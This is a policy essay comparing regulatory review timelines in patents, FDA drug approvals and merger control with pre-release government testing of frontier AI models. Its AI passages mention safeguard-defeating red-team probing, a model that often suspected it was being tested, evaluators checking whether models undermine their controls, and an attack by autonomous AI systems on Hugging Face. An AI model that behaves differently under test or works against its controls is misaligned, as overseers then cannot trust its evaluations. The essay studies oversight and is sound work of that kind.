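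Frakes and Wasserman's later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), deals with this problem better. In February 2010, the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade. Examiners of drug patents had roughly 18 to 25 hours per application, so this was about a tenth more time. The quality of "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as the dose or the way a patient takes the drug, then rose on the study's measures. Because the extra time did not depend on promotion, a change in supervision is an unlikely explanation.

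They also found that promotion made secondary patents about 10 points less likely to pass in Europe but had no such effect on patents for active ingredients. Chemical structures are fairly easy to search for, so examiners could probably still search properly in the shorter time. The effect on secondary patents was also larger when examiners lacked a European search report on the same invention, which suggests that another office's work can partly substitute for time.

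### From patent hours to AI testing days

Time pressure mainly leads patent examiners to grant applications they should reject. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it has to grant it, and a grant needs almost no written justification. Testers under Executive Order 14409 are in a similar position, because if they run out of time before they find a problem, they have nothing to report and the developer releases the model. More time would therefore mostly reduce the number of problems they miss.

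The finding about obviousness probably applies to AI reviews too. Testers in a hurry can still run a standard set of questions, but they may not work out how an attacker could combine three harmless-looking abilities into a serious attack. A short window should do less damage if testers can see the developer's results or another institute's.

The figures for patent examination don't apply to AI reviews. Examiners mostly read documents, whereas AI testers have to run experiments, and nobody has found the AI equivalent of 45 hours. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it, while a court can strike down a bad patent years later.

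The studies also measure hours of work, not the length of the window. If an AI testing body got 90 days instead of 30, but had the same staff and three times as many models to review at once, it would have no more hours to spend on each model.

### Drug reviews in one or two months

The FDA has recently tried review windows about as short as the one for AI models in the United States. In June 2025, then-commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The vouchers went to products that served one of five national priorities, which included affordability and domestic manufacturing as well as medical need.

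The target covers only part of the work. FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* lists about 60 days of work before submission, then a shortened check for completeness, then a review of one to two months. Even a voucher drug that stays on schedule takes more than three months from the agency's first serious look at the material to its decision.

*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by 12 November 2026. It had approved 12 of the drugs, and nine were still in the programme. The remaining drug is presumably bitopertin, a treatment for a rare blood disorder, which the FDA rejected. That decision took four months, twice the upper end of the target, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

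Other reviews also ran late. In January 2026, Reuters reported from internal documents that reviewers had delayed at least four decisions past their target dates. At least seven reviews had begun by then. Reviewers had planned to decide by 21 November 2025 whether more patients could use Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, but delayed the decision by more than a month after reports of serious side effects, including a death that the agency considered related to treatment. With bitopertin, they had doubts about one of the trial measures and wanted to check whether people might abuse the drug.

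The list of approvals in FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives the date of each decision but not the date the review began, so we can't use it to count all the late decisions.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the delays were "a very good sign", because they showed that the agency was willing to stop and say it wasn't sure. That seems right, at least for the two drugs with known concerns. Reviewers had a short target, but they could overrun it when they found something worrying, and they could still refuse the drug.

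A short deadline may put reviewers under pressure to skip routine checks. In *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), current and former staff describe the review of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill. The company wanted the FDA to finish its usual 60-day filing check in one week, and they settled on two weeks. One person involved said that important data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA has since approved the pill. These accounts come from anonymous staff, many of them unhappy with the programme, but the pressure they describe is what one might expect from a deadline.

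The FDA already had a fast route for cancer drugs whose trial results were easy to interpret and whose applications seemed unlikely to need extra time. Approvals by that route took a median of 3.3 months and as little as 11 days, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*. For individual drugs, then, Harvard Medical School professor Aaron Kesselheim went too far when he told Perrone that a review in one to two months "just does not have scientific precedent". But the FDA chose those cancer drugs because they looked easy to review, and its staff told Perrone that they had deliberately picked some early voucher drugs for the same reason. These approvals show that reviewers can finish a well-prepared, straightforward case in weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about cases that turn out to be difficult.

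Critics warned from the start that the pilot could endanger patients. Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, called the timelines "absurdly short" (Axios, *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence*, 2026). A formal comment published by CSPI (2026), a consumer group, opposed the pilot partly because of its speed. There is no good evidence yet on whether the approved drugs are less safe, because the first approval was in December 2025 and serious warnings often come years later.

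Twelve approvals may never be enough to show whether very fast review makes severe safety problems more common. Suppose that 5% of drugs normally develop such a problem, as in the comparison group of Carpenter's revised data, and that very fast review triples this to 15%. The chance of seeing no problem among 12 drugs would be about 54% at the normal rate and 14% at the tripled rate, so a clean record would be only mildly reassuring.

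The fast reviews may also have hurt patients with other diseases. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* warns that such short reviews require the agency to pull experienced reviewers off other applications, and about a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left in the year before Perrone's report. But the programme brought several drugs to market at least eight months sooner, a large benefit if they work.

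Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department says it is continuing. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine remaining drugs.

### How long AI tests take

The time an AI evaluation needs depends mostly on the kind of test. Automated benchmarks are the quickest. Testers give the model a fixed set of problems, such as finding flaws in software, and a program scores the answers. Once testers have working access to the model, a run may take hours or days. But the first score is often lower than the model can achieve, because performance depends on the tools and instructions testers give it, and these take time to improve.

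METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025. It reported that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The model may therefore be more capable than the report suggests, which could lead reviewers to underestimate its risks.

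The time needed for expert probing, in which specialists look for ways around a model's safeguards, is much harder to predict. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute described tests of two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a method that defeated the first model's safeguards against biological misuse across a wide range of requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. Both searches would fit into any window under discussion. But searches get longer as safeguards improve, and a team that finds nothing in two weeks can't be sure it would find nothing in a third.

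Reviewers find some problems only after the window has closed. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a web browser, and used that time largely to learn how the product worked. It then attacked the released version and found two security flaws that, combined with other weaknesses, could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

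An older example suggests that some capabilities take even longer to find. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but was now giving some testers only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. This is weak evidence for a two-month minimum, because it is one person's recollection of an early model and testers have better tools today.

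Controlled trials take the longest. To learn whether a model helps people do dangerous work, researchers have to recruit participants, give only some of them the model, and wait while both groups attempt the task. A small trial that involves only planning on paper can take a couple of days once the participants are in place, but laboratory trials take much longer. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a trial from June to August 2025 in which 153 novices attempted tasks related to producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A trial like that could not be completed in 30 days and would be hard to finish in 90.

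Short evaluations are harder to interpret when a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested, because its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first received it. Apollo found no blatant misbehaviour, but the model often said that it might be in a test, which made the usual tests uninformative. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments needed to learn more would have taken too long.

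Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. As a guide, that means at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most kinds of serious risk and most test methods. The American window of 30 days is almost the same length, but it is a maximum that a developer can cut short rather than a minimum for good work.

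### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The draft order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 allowed up to 90 days of government access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Trump called off the signing, reportedly because he feared the order would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The version he signed on 2 June set the figure at 30 days.

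Accounts differ on whether the 90-day window would have been compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft as mandatory testing, while BGR calls both versions voluntary. This matters because many of the companies' reported objections were to mandatory testing. They said it would slow innovation, put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms with no equivalent requirement, and set a precedent for government control over releases. The objection about precedent would apply even to a mandatory one-week review.

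China's filing requirement can hold up a launch there for months, but it doesn't apply to services offered only abroad, so it need not delay a Chinese model's release to the rest of the world. A company held up for 90 days by an American review could still lose foreign customers.

A better argument for 14 days is that a longer window would delay defenders. The government gets the model before other trusted partners do, so each extra day also keeps it from companies that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Attackers may act in the meantime. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that other AI systems will develop similar hacking abilities, and that not all of them will have the same restrictions.

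Most customers would lose little by waiting 30 days. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), George Ng of GGWP, a content moderation company, says businesses already have highly capable models for common tasks like reviewing documents, though cybersecurity and defence users might be more sensitive to delay. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security firm EdgeRunner AI, says a short review that improves security is "often worth the tradeoff". Thirty days, unlike 14, would also be long enough for METR's three weeks with o3 or the EU's 20 business days.

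The case for 90 days is that it allows slower tests. In that time, Apollo might have designed new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6, and testers could look for the sort of ability that reportedly took two months to emerge in GPT-4. But defenders could wait up to 60 days longer than with a 30-day window, and a small staff might spend much of that time on other models. Thirty days of full access looks like the best of the three windows for a first examination, because benchmarks and a good deal of expert probing fit into it, and a laboratory trial might not fit even into 90.

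## When the clock starts: complete filings and work done beforehand

Testers learn much less from thirty days of access if they spend the first ten waiting for a working login or asking which safeguards are switched on. Agencies with short official windows often avoid this problem by having work done before the review clock starts. The filer prepares more thoroughly, and officials may also do a good part of their own review during that period. The real wait can therefore be several times as long as the official one.

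### Pre-notification in European merger control

The European Commission has 25 working days for the first stage of a merger review, whether the deal is simple or complicated. It therefore tends to do much of the review before the companies formally file, to avoid running out of time (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, 2025, in *Merger Control 2025*). Lawyers call this earlier period *pre-notification*.

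The companies send officials a draft filing, the officials ask questions, and the companies revise the draft until the officials signal that it is complete. This may take a week or two in simplified cases and many months in complex ones, according to the lawyers Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026) in *Merger Control 2026*.

Companies could file earlier, but they have good reasons to wait. If the Commission finds the filing incomplete, the 25 days haven't started. If officials still have serious doubts on day 25, they can open an in-depth investigation that lasts months. A company that expects awkward questions would usually rather answer them before filing, while it can still offer to change the deal.

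Belgium has a similar national system, and the Belgian Competition Authority says it deals with many potential problems before companies file. Between 2022 and 2024 it cleared every deal that raised significant concerns except one, which the companies abandoned. It cleared these deals in the first stage, after the companies had agreed to changes.

The Belgian authority also measures the wait before formal review. In 2024, its simplified cases spent an average of 45 working days in pre-notification and then 8 in formal review, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. About 85% of the time had passed before the official clock started. The authority could accurately report clearing such deals in under two weeks, although the companies wait about two and a half months.

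The companies' lawyers spend some of those 45 days writing answers, so not all of them are review time. EU-wide figures have the same problem. A tracker of long EU investigations published on JD Supra (2021) counts pre-notification from a deal's announcement to its filing, including any weeks before anyone sent the Commission anything.

### Britain's targets for pre-notification

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has tried to shorten its pre-notification stage, which has no legal time limit. The average length rose from 34 working days in 2015/16 to 71 in 2024/25, according to CMA figures hosted by the Law Society of England and Wales.

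In 2025 the CMA set targets of finishing pre-notification within 40 working days and clearing straightforward deals within 25 working days of the start of the formal first stage, for which the law allows 40. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA also now routinely invites public comments during pre-notification, so competitors and customers can give evidence before the official clock starts.

In 2025/26 the CMA met both targets in every case it counted. Companies opted out of the pre-notification target twice, and the CMA suspended it once. Pre-notification averaged 39 working days in cases subject to the target, and the formal stage averaged 24 working days in straightforward cases.

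The fall from 71 days to 39 overstates the improvement, because the second figure covers only cases where the CMA received a draft filing on or after 20 June 2025. The average for all cases that year was 57 days, but some of those had started under the old system, so the true effect is probably in between. Even 39 days is longer than the CMA's average in any year before 2020/21.

The averages are also close to the limits. If no case takes more than 40 days and the average is 39, for every case that finishes in 20 days, 19 others must take the full 40. Most cases must therefore have ended in the last few days before the limit, the same pattern of bunching that Carpenter found at the FDA. The figures don't show whether the CMA's questions became less thorough.

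The 40 days start when companies submit a full draft filing, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). They exclude earlier talks and time spent on drafts that officials consider insufficiently detailed. A target for pre-notification could therefore create another unmeasured stage before the clock starts. Meeting the target also depends on the filers, and the CMA (2026) wrote after a year that some still behaved in ways that slowed reviews.

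### Completeness checks at the FDA

The FDA has a more formal way to keep poor filings from using up its time. When a company applies to sell a new drug, the agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If an essential study is missing, or reviewers can't work with the data, the FDA can refuse to file the application. The company then has to fix the problem and resubmit. A refusal isn't a judgement on the drug, but the delay is expensive enough to make companies check their applications before submitting them.

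Until 2012 those 60 days counted towards the FDA's target, so reviewers had used up two of the 10 months for a standard application by the time they knew it was complete. Under a programme that began in October 2012, the clock for entirely new drugs and biological products starts after the 60 days. With the 60 days added, a decision on a standard application for one of these products is now due 12 months after submission, and a decision on a priority application is due after eight months.

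The programme also added meetings between the company and the FDA. Before submission, they discuss what a complete application should contain. Halfway through the review, officials tell the company what problems they have found so far, and the two sides meet again before the decision to discuss unresolved problems. The company can then respond to problems during the review instead of first learning of them in a rejection letter.

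Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016) independently evaluated roughly the first four years of the programme. FDA's *PDUFA V Program Assessment* (2017) compares 171 applications under the programme with 219 earlier ones. The FDA approved 79.5% of the programme applications in the first round of review, compared with 54.8% of the earlier ones. It sent back 29 programme applications and 92 earlier ones.

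Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The rate had not been climbing quickly beforehand either, since Booz Allen, a consulting firm, found a first-round approval rate of 50% for 185 applications received between 2002 and 2007. Booz Allen also found that biological products did better than other drugs, but their share of applications rose only from 33% before the programme to 36% under it. For applications filed in the 2024 financial year, the FDA reported preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones.

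The programme may not explain all of the increase in approvals. In 2012 Congress also created a scheme that gives companies more intensive advice while they develop especially promising drugs, and this could have raised the approval rate too. A higher approval rate also doesn't show that the decisions were right. Reviewers who talk to a company more often might understand its drug better, or they might become more willing to approve it.

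If better preparation did prevent rejections, the two extra months may have saved time overall. Suppose a rejected company needs another 12 months to do more work and get through a second round. With a 10-month review and a first-round approval rate of 55%, the average wait is 10 + 0.45 × 12 = 15.4 months. With a 12-month wait and a rate of 80%, it is 12 + 0.20 × 12 = 14.4 months. (The 12 months for a second round is invented.)

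The timing of the meetings also matters. In an earlier evaluation published by the FDA, the agency's reviewers said that early and continuing discussion was the most important way to identify problems. Meetings held before companies began their main trials seemed to contribute significantly to first-round approval, while those just before submission had less effect. By then the trials are over, and a company can do little to fix a badly designed one. AI testers would similarly gain more from discussing tests with a developer during training than in the week before they get access.

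### The expanded American merger form

American merger officials have only 30 days to decide whether a deal needs a closer look, so they need good information on the first day. On 10 February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) introduced a new notification form, which required many more documents and written explanations at the outset, according to Katten, a law firm. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had already sued, arguing that the agency hadn't justified the burden.

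A federal judge in Texas struck down the form on 12 February 2026. One of his reasons, as JD Supra's *Court Vacates the 2024 FTC HSR Filing Rule* (2026) explains, was that the FTC hadn't considered less burdensome options, such as asking for extra information voluntarily when a deal warranted it. (HSR stands for Hart-Scott-Rodino, the law that requires companies to notify the government of large mergers.)

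The FTC appealed. It complained that the judge had demanded evidence of an actual anticompetitive merger that the extra information would have prevented, according to *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* by the law firm WilmerHale (2026). Any agency would find that test hard to meet, because officials rarely know what they would have learned from a document they never received.

The appeals court refused to keep the expanded form in force during the appeal, and companies have been able to use the old one since 19 March 2026. The FTC still accepts the new form from companies that prefer it, according to Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026). The appeal was still pending that spring. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* points out that the rule could return, and that officials can meanwhile ask for similar information during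 the first 30 days. Officials who get the information this way have less time to review it than if it had come with the filing.

A demanding form is easier to justify for AI than for mergers. The merger form burdened every company that had to notify a deal, even though most deals are harmless. A review of the most capable AI models affects only a few large developers. But the American AI framework is voluntary, so a developer that finds the paperwork excessive can stay out.

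### Drug reviews that begin before filing

The FDA's Real-Time Oncology Review, which began in 2018, starts the work even earlier. A company with a promising cancer drug sends the agency its main trial results and the data behind them while it is still writing the rest of the application. Reviewers can check the analysis and raise problems before the company formally submits the application.

The FDA used this route to approve cancer drugs in a median of 3.3 months. That time is counted from formal submission, so it excludes the work reviewers had already done. A government that wants similar speed would also have to start reviewing before formal submission.

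An AI developer could do something similar by sending testers an early version of a model. The testers could use it to adapt their software and find out which tools improve the model's performance, then repeat the important tests on the final version.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some private evaluators have gone further and moved into the developers' offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model come too late for some risks. It gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than any such test.

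METR prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to tests tied to a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. Periodic assessments make sense for risks that arise inside the company, but they can't replace a test of the final version if the concern is what the public could do with the model.

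Anthropic has so far given outsiders the deepest access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

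METR had already been working at Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. A government would need about six full-time testers to put in the same hours within 30 days, and they would have much less time to follow up a surprising answer.

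METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

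In September 2026 Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They involve Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which study how models behave and work internally.

Apollo's stay is the longest whose length is known. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these terms, along with METR's task, which is to look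 for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get anything extra they ask for. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

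Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

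An evaluator's closeness to a developer can weaken its independence even without payment. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, and METR refuses funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free computing from them. But the developer controls access, and an evaluator that publishes a damaging report might not be invited back. Transluce, for instance, hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and the details are still undecided. People who work beside a company's engineers for months may also come to share their assumptions. There is no evidence that this has softened any of the reports so far, and METR's frankness about Anthropic's redactions is a good sign.

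Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Embedded evaluators could give a government review a head start, but only if officials can see their work. Under Transluce's published terms, its unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government that wanted to rely on such reports would need developers to agree in advance to share them.

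### What a complete AI submission would contain

The list below is a proposal for what testers should have before the review clock starts, drawn from the older systems and recent practice in AI testing.

- The exact model version that the developer plans to release, with a way for testers to confirm that nobody has changed it. Earlier versions are useful for preparation. With o3, OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and the final candidates, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit.
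- The safeguards that will apply at release, including any filters and account monitoring, with a description of what each should stop.
- A version without those safeguards, where testers need one to measure a dangerous ability. If a model refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it would be able to write one for a user who got round the refusal. This version needs stricter security than the public one.
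- A computing budget that is large enough for the planned tests.
- The developer's own test results, including failures, in enough detail for testers to repeat them. If it has written a risk report, they should get the unredacted text, as METR did for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
- The planned form of release: who will get the model, which tools it can use, and whether people will be able to download it.

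The computing budget can decide whether a review fits into its window at all. Suppose testers want 5,000 attempts at difficult hacking tasks, and each attempt takes six hours. If the developer's servers let them run 20 attempts at a time, the test takes 62 days. If they can run 100 at a time, it takes less than 13. (These numbers are invented.)

Officials would need a time limit for the completeness check too, or they could gain extra weeks by asking for one more document. They might have three working days to run a short test of their access and name anything missing. If nothing was missing, the clock would count from the day of submission. If something was, it would count from the day the last missing item arrived. Executive Order 14409 would make this difficult, because its window is counted back from the developer's chosen date.

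Some later changes should restart the clock, such as training the model further in a way that makes it noticeably more capable, removing or weakening a safeguard, or deciding to let people download a model that the developer had planned to keep on its own servers. If the developer adds a tool, such as a web browser, testers may need only enough extra time to test what the model can do with it.

Fixing a weakness that testers have reported should not restart the clock. If it did, developers would have a reason to put off the fix until after release. Testers should get a few days to check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else. Changes to price or appearance need no extra time.

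To decide whether a model has become noticeably more capable, the developer could rerun an agreed set of benchmarks and report whether the scores rose by more than they normally vary between runs. Testers should compare the new scores with those of the version they first received. Otherwise, a developer could make a series of small improvements, none of which restarted the clock, and release a much more capable model than the one the testers had tested.

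## What happens when time runs out

Even a review that starts on the right day with a complete submission can run out of time before officials have decided. A default rule then determines what happens. The four main options are to clear the product, block it, let the agency take more time, or let the product go ahead under conditions.

### Which mistakes each rule favours

Suppose an agency receives filings for 100 products and runs out of time on 20 of them, of which 2 are harmful and 18 are safe. If products are cleared automatically when time runs out, all 20 go ahead, including the 2 harmful ones. If they are blocked automatically, the 2 harmful products are stopped, but so are the 18 safe ones. If the agency takes another 30 days and then decides every case correctly, the 18 safe products are each delayed by 30 days. If all 20 go ahead under conditions, the harmful ones probably do less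 damage, but the safe ones carry restrictions they didn't need.

In a hypothetical case with nine safe products for every harmful one, automatic approval at the deadline is better than automatic rejection if releasing a harmful product does less than nine times the damage of blocking a safe one. This calculation should use the ratio among cases still undecided at the deadline. Those cases probably include a higher share of harmful products than average, because officials tend to finish the easy cases first.

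The default also changes how officials and filers behave before time runs out. If silence counts as approval, officials have to object in time to stop a product, and a filer with something to hide gains by answering questions slowly. If silence blocks release, an official can stop a product by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. Some legal systems deal with this by treating silence as a formal refusal, which the applicant can take to court. French administrative law did so for most requests until 2014, when it began treating two months' silence as acceptance, with a long list of exceptions.

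Extensions need a maximum length, because a deadline that an agency can extend without limit doesn't really constrain it. Preferably, each extension should also have a reason that outsiders can check.

### The American merger clock

American merger law lets companies go ahead with a merger if officials don't act by the deadline, but officials can extend the deadline first. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the process.

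After both companies file, they must wait 30 days before closing the deal, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash directly for their shares (a cash tender offer) or the deal is a bankruptcy sale. They can be fined up to $53,088 a day for closing early. During the wait, the FTC and the Justice Department agree on which of them, if either, will look into the deal. They opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of deals in the year to September 2025.

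If the investigating agency still has concerns, it can open a second-stage review by issuing a "second request" for documents and data before the first period ends. The companies can't close the deal until both have substantially complied, which can take months, and another 30 days have passed (10 in a cash tender offer). After that, they may close unless the agency stops them, which normally requires persuading a judge.

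The agencies issued 41 second requests that year, in 2.1% of the 1,944 deals where they could have. Among deals worth more than $10 billion, they did so in 4 of 19 (21%). The overall share has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% since 2016.

The agencies also took action against 16 notified deals during the year, counting those that companies abandoned or restructured under pressure. That is less than 1% of all the deals but equal to about 40% of the number of second requests. Some of the actions arose from earlier requests, so the comparison is inexact, but undecided deals are clearly much more worrying in the second stage than in the first. Letting a deal proceed if the agencies haven't acted by the deadline is easy to defend on day 30, when nearly every deal is harmless. In the second stage, it is safe only because officials have had time to prepare a lawsuit.

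Companies often lengthen merger reviews by signing timing agreements, in which they promise not to close the deal before a certain date. Akin (2026), a law firm that tracks these reviews, reports that second-stage reviews have been getting shorter under the Trump administration and that the agencies publicise relatively few of the outcomes.

Officials can end the initial waiting period early for deals that are plainly harmless. In 2016 they granted 80% of requests to do so. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and granted only 5 of the 1,345 requests made in the 2022 fiscal year, so the 30-day limit on the agency became a minimum wait for nearly all the companies that asked. Early release had partly recovered by 2025, when officials granted 265 of 911 requests.

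### Expiry without approval

When the American waiting period ends, the companies can close the deal, but the government hasn't approved it. The law expressly allows the government to sue later. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which had gone through merger review in 2012 and 2014. A judge ruled against the agency in November 2025.

When time runs out, companies can close a deal before the regulator has ordered a remedy. The owner of 7-Eleven did this in May 2021 when it bought Speedway, a chain of petrol stations, after the companies had extended their timing agreement several times. In *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2021) wrote that all the commissioners had reason to believe the deal was illegal, and she blamed her own agency for breaking the agreement and leaving consumers unprotected. The FTC secured the sale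 of 293 stores the following month.

That August, during a surge in mergers, the FTC announced that it had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it couldn't fully investigate in time. The letters warned that the investigation remained open and that companies closing their deals were "doing so at their own risk".

The FTC sent at least 204 of these warnings between June 2021 and July 2022, according to *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*, a Bloomberg story carried in The Day. Most deals involve two filers, so the warnings probably covered about 100 deals. By comparison, the FTC issued 68 second requests in the two fiscal years to September 2022.

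The letters don't seem to have stopped any mergers. Pfizer announced that it had closed its $6.7 billion purchase of Arena Pharmaceuticals two days after receiving one. Baxter, Thermo Fisher and Clarivate also closed deals soon after receiving letters. When Bloomberg published the story, nearly three years after the letters began, the FTC hadn't tried to undo any of the mergers. Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, said that in some cases the agency hadn't even begun to investigate. According to a 2024 report by Republican staff in the House of Representatives, FTC managers testified that investigations did not continue after the letters went out.

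Wilson objected that the letters broke a bargain in which companies accept the cost and delay of notification and can then be fairly confident that the government won't later break up the merged business. She pointed out that many companies report deals they don't have to, just to get this assurance. An FTC spokesman replied that the letters gave companies clarity and reminded them that the agency would stay vigilant.

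Wilson's argument is stronger. An agency needs to be able to reopen a case when new evidence appears, but the law already allowed that. A letter adds something only if someone is still investigating. *Wachtell Lipton Offers Antitrust Insights from the Administration's First Six Months* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, July 2025) reported that a senior Justice Department official had promised not to send such letters.

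### Deemed approval in the European Union

The European Commission can prohibit a merger itself, without going to court. If it doesn't decide in time, the EU's merger regulation treats the deal as compatible with the common market. This amounts to a clearance, which is more than the companies would get in the United States if regulators there did nothing.

The first stage lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer changes to the deal or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second stage of 90 working days. An offer of changes on or after day 55 extends this to 105, and the companies can request or agree to up to 20 more. The second stage can therefore last up to 125 working days, or about six months.

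The Commission can also stop the clock when a company fails to supply information it has formally demanded. Companies therefore can't use up the review period by withholding documents, but the second stage can last much longer in calendar time.

The two main extensions have sensible triggers. When a company offers to sell a factory, for example, officials get extra days to ask competitors and customers whether the sale would solve the problem. They can't get extra days merely because they have fallen behind. An AI review could copy this rule. If a developer proposed a new safeguard on day 25 of 30, testers would get a fixed number of extra days to attack it.

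If the Commission did not decide in time, even a deal that worried it would be cleared, which gives it another reason to do so much of its work before companies file.

### How often merger officials get it wrong

A few economists have tried to measure both kinds of error in merger control by looking at share prices. If a merger will let companies raise prices, their competitors can usually charge more too, so the competitors' shares should rise when the merger is announced. If it will make the merged company more efficient, its competitors face a tougher rival and their shares should fall.

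*The Political Economy of European Merger Control* (Duso, Neven and Röller, 2007) applied this test to 167 EU mergers from 1990 to 2002 and compared the results with the Commission's decisions. A later VoxEU column on this research defines a false objection as a merger that investors saw as good for competition but the Commission blocked or allowed only with changes, and a false clearance as one that investors saw as harmful but the Commission let through. The study found that protecting consumers couldn't fully explain the decisions. The countries and industries involved also mattered, as did aspects of the procedure.

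Share prices are an unreliable standard for judging officials. A competitor's shares may rise because investors expect someone to buy that company next, or barely move because the merger affects only one of its fifty products. If the Commission had decided all 167 cases correctly but share prices were misleading in one case out of five, the method would still count about 33 errors. The study is good evidence that the Commission's decisions often differed from investors' judgments, but weaker evidence about how many of those decisions were wrong.

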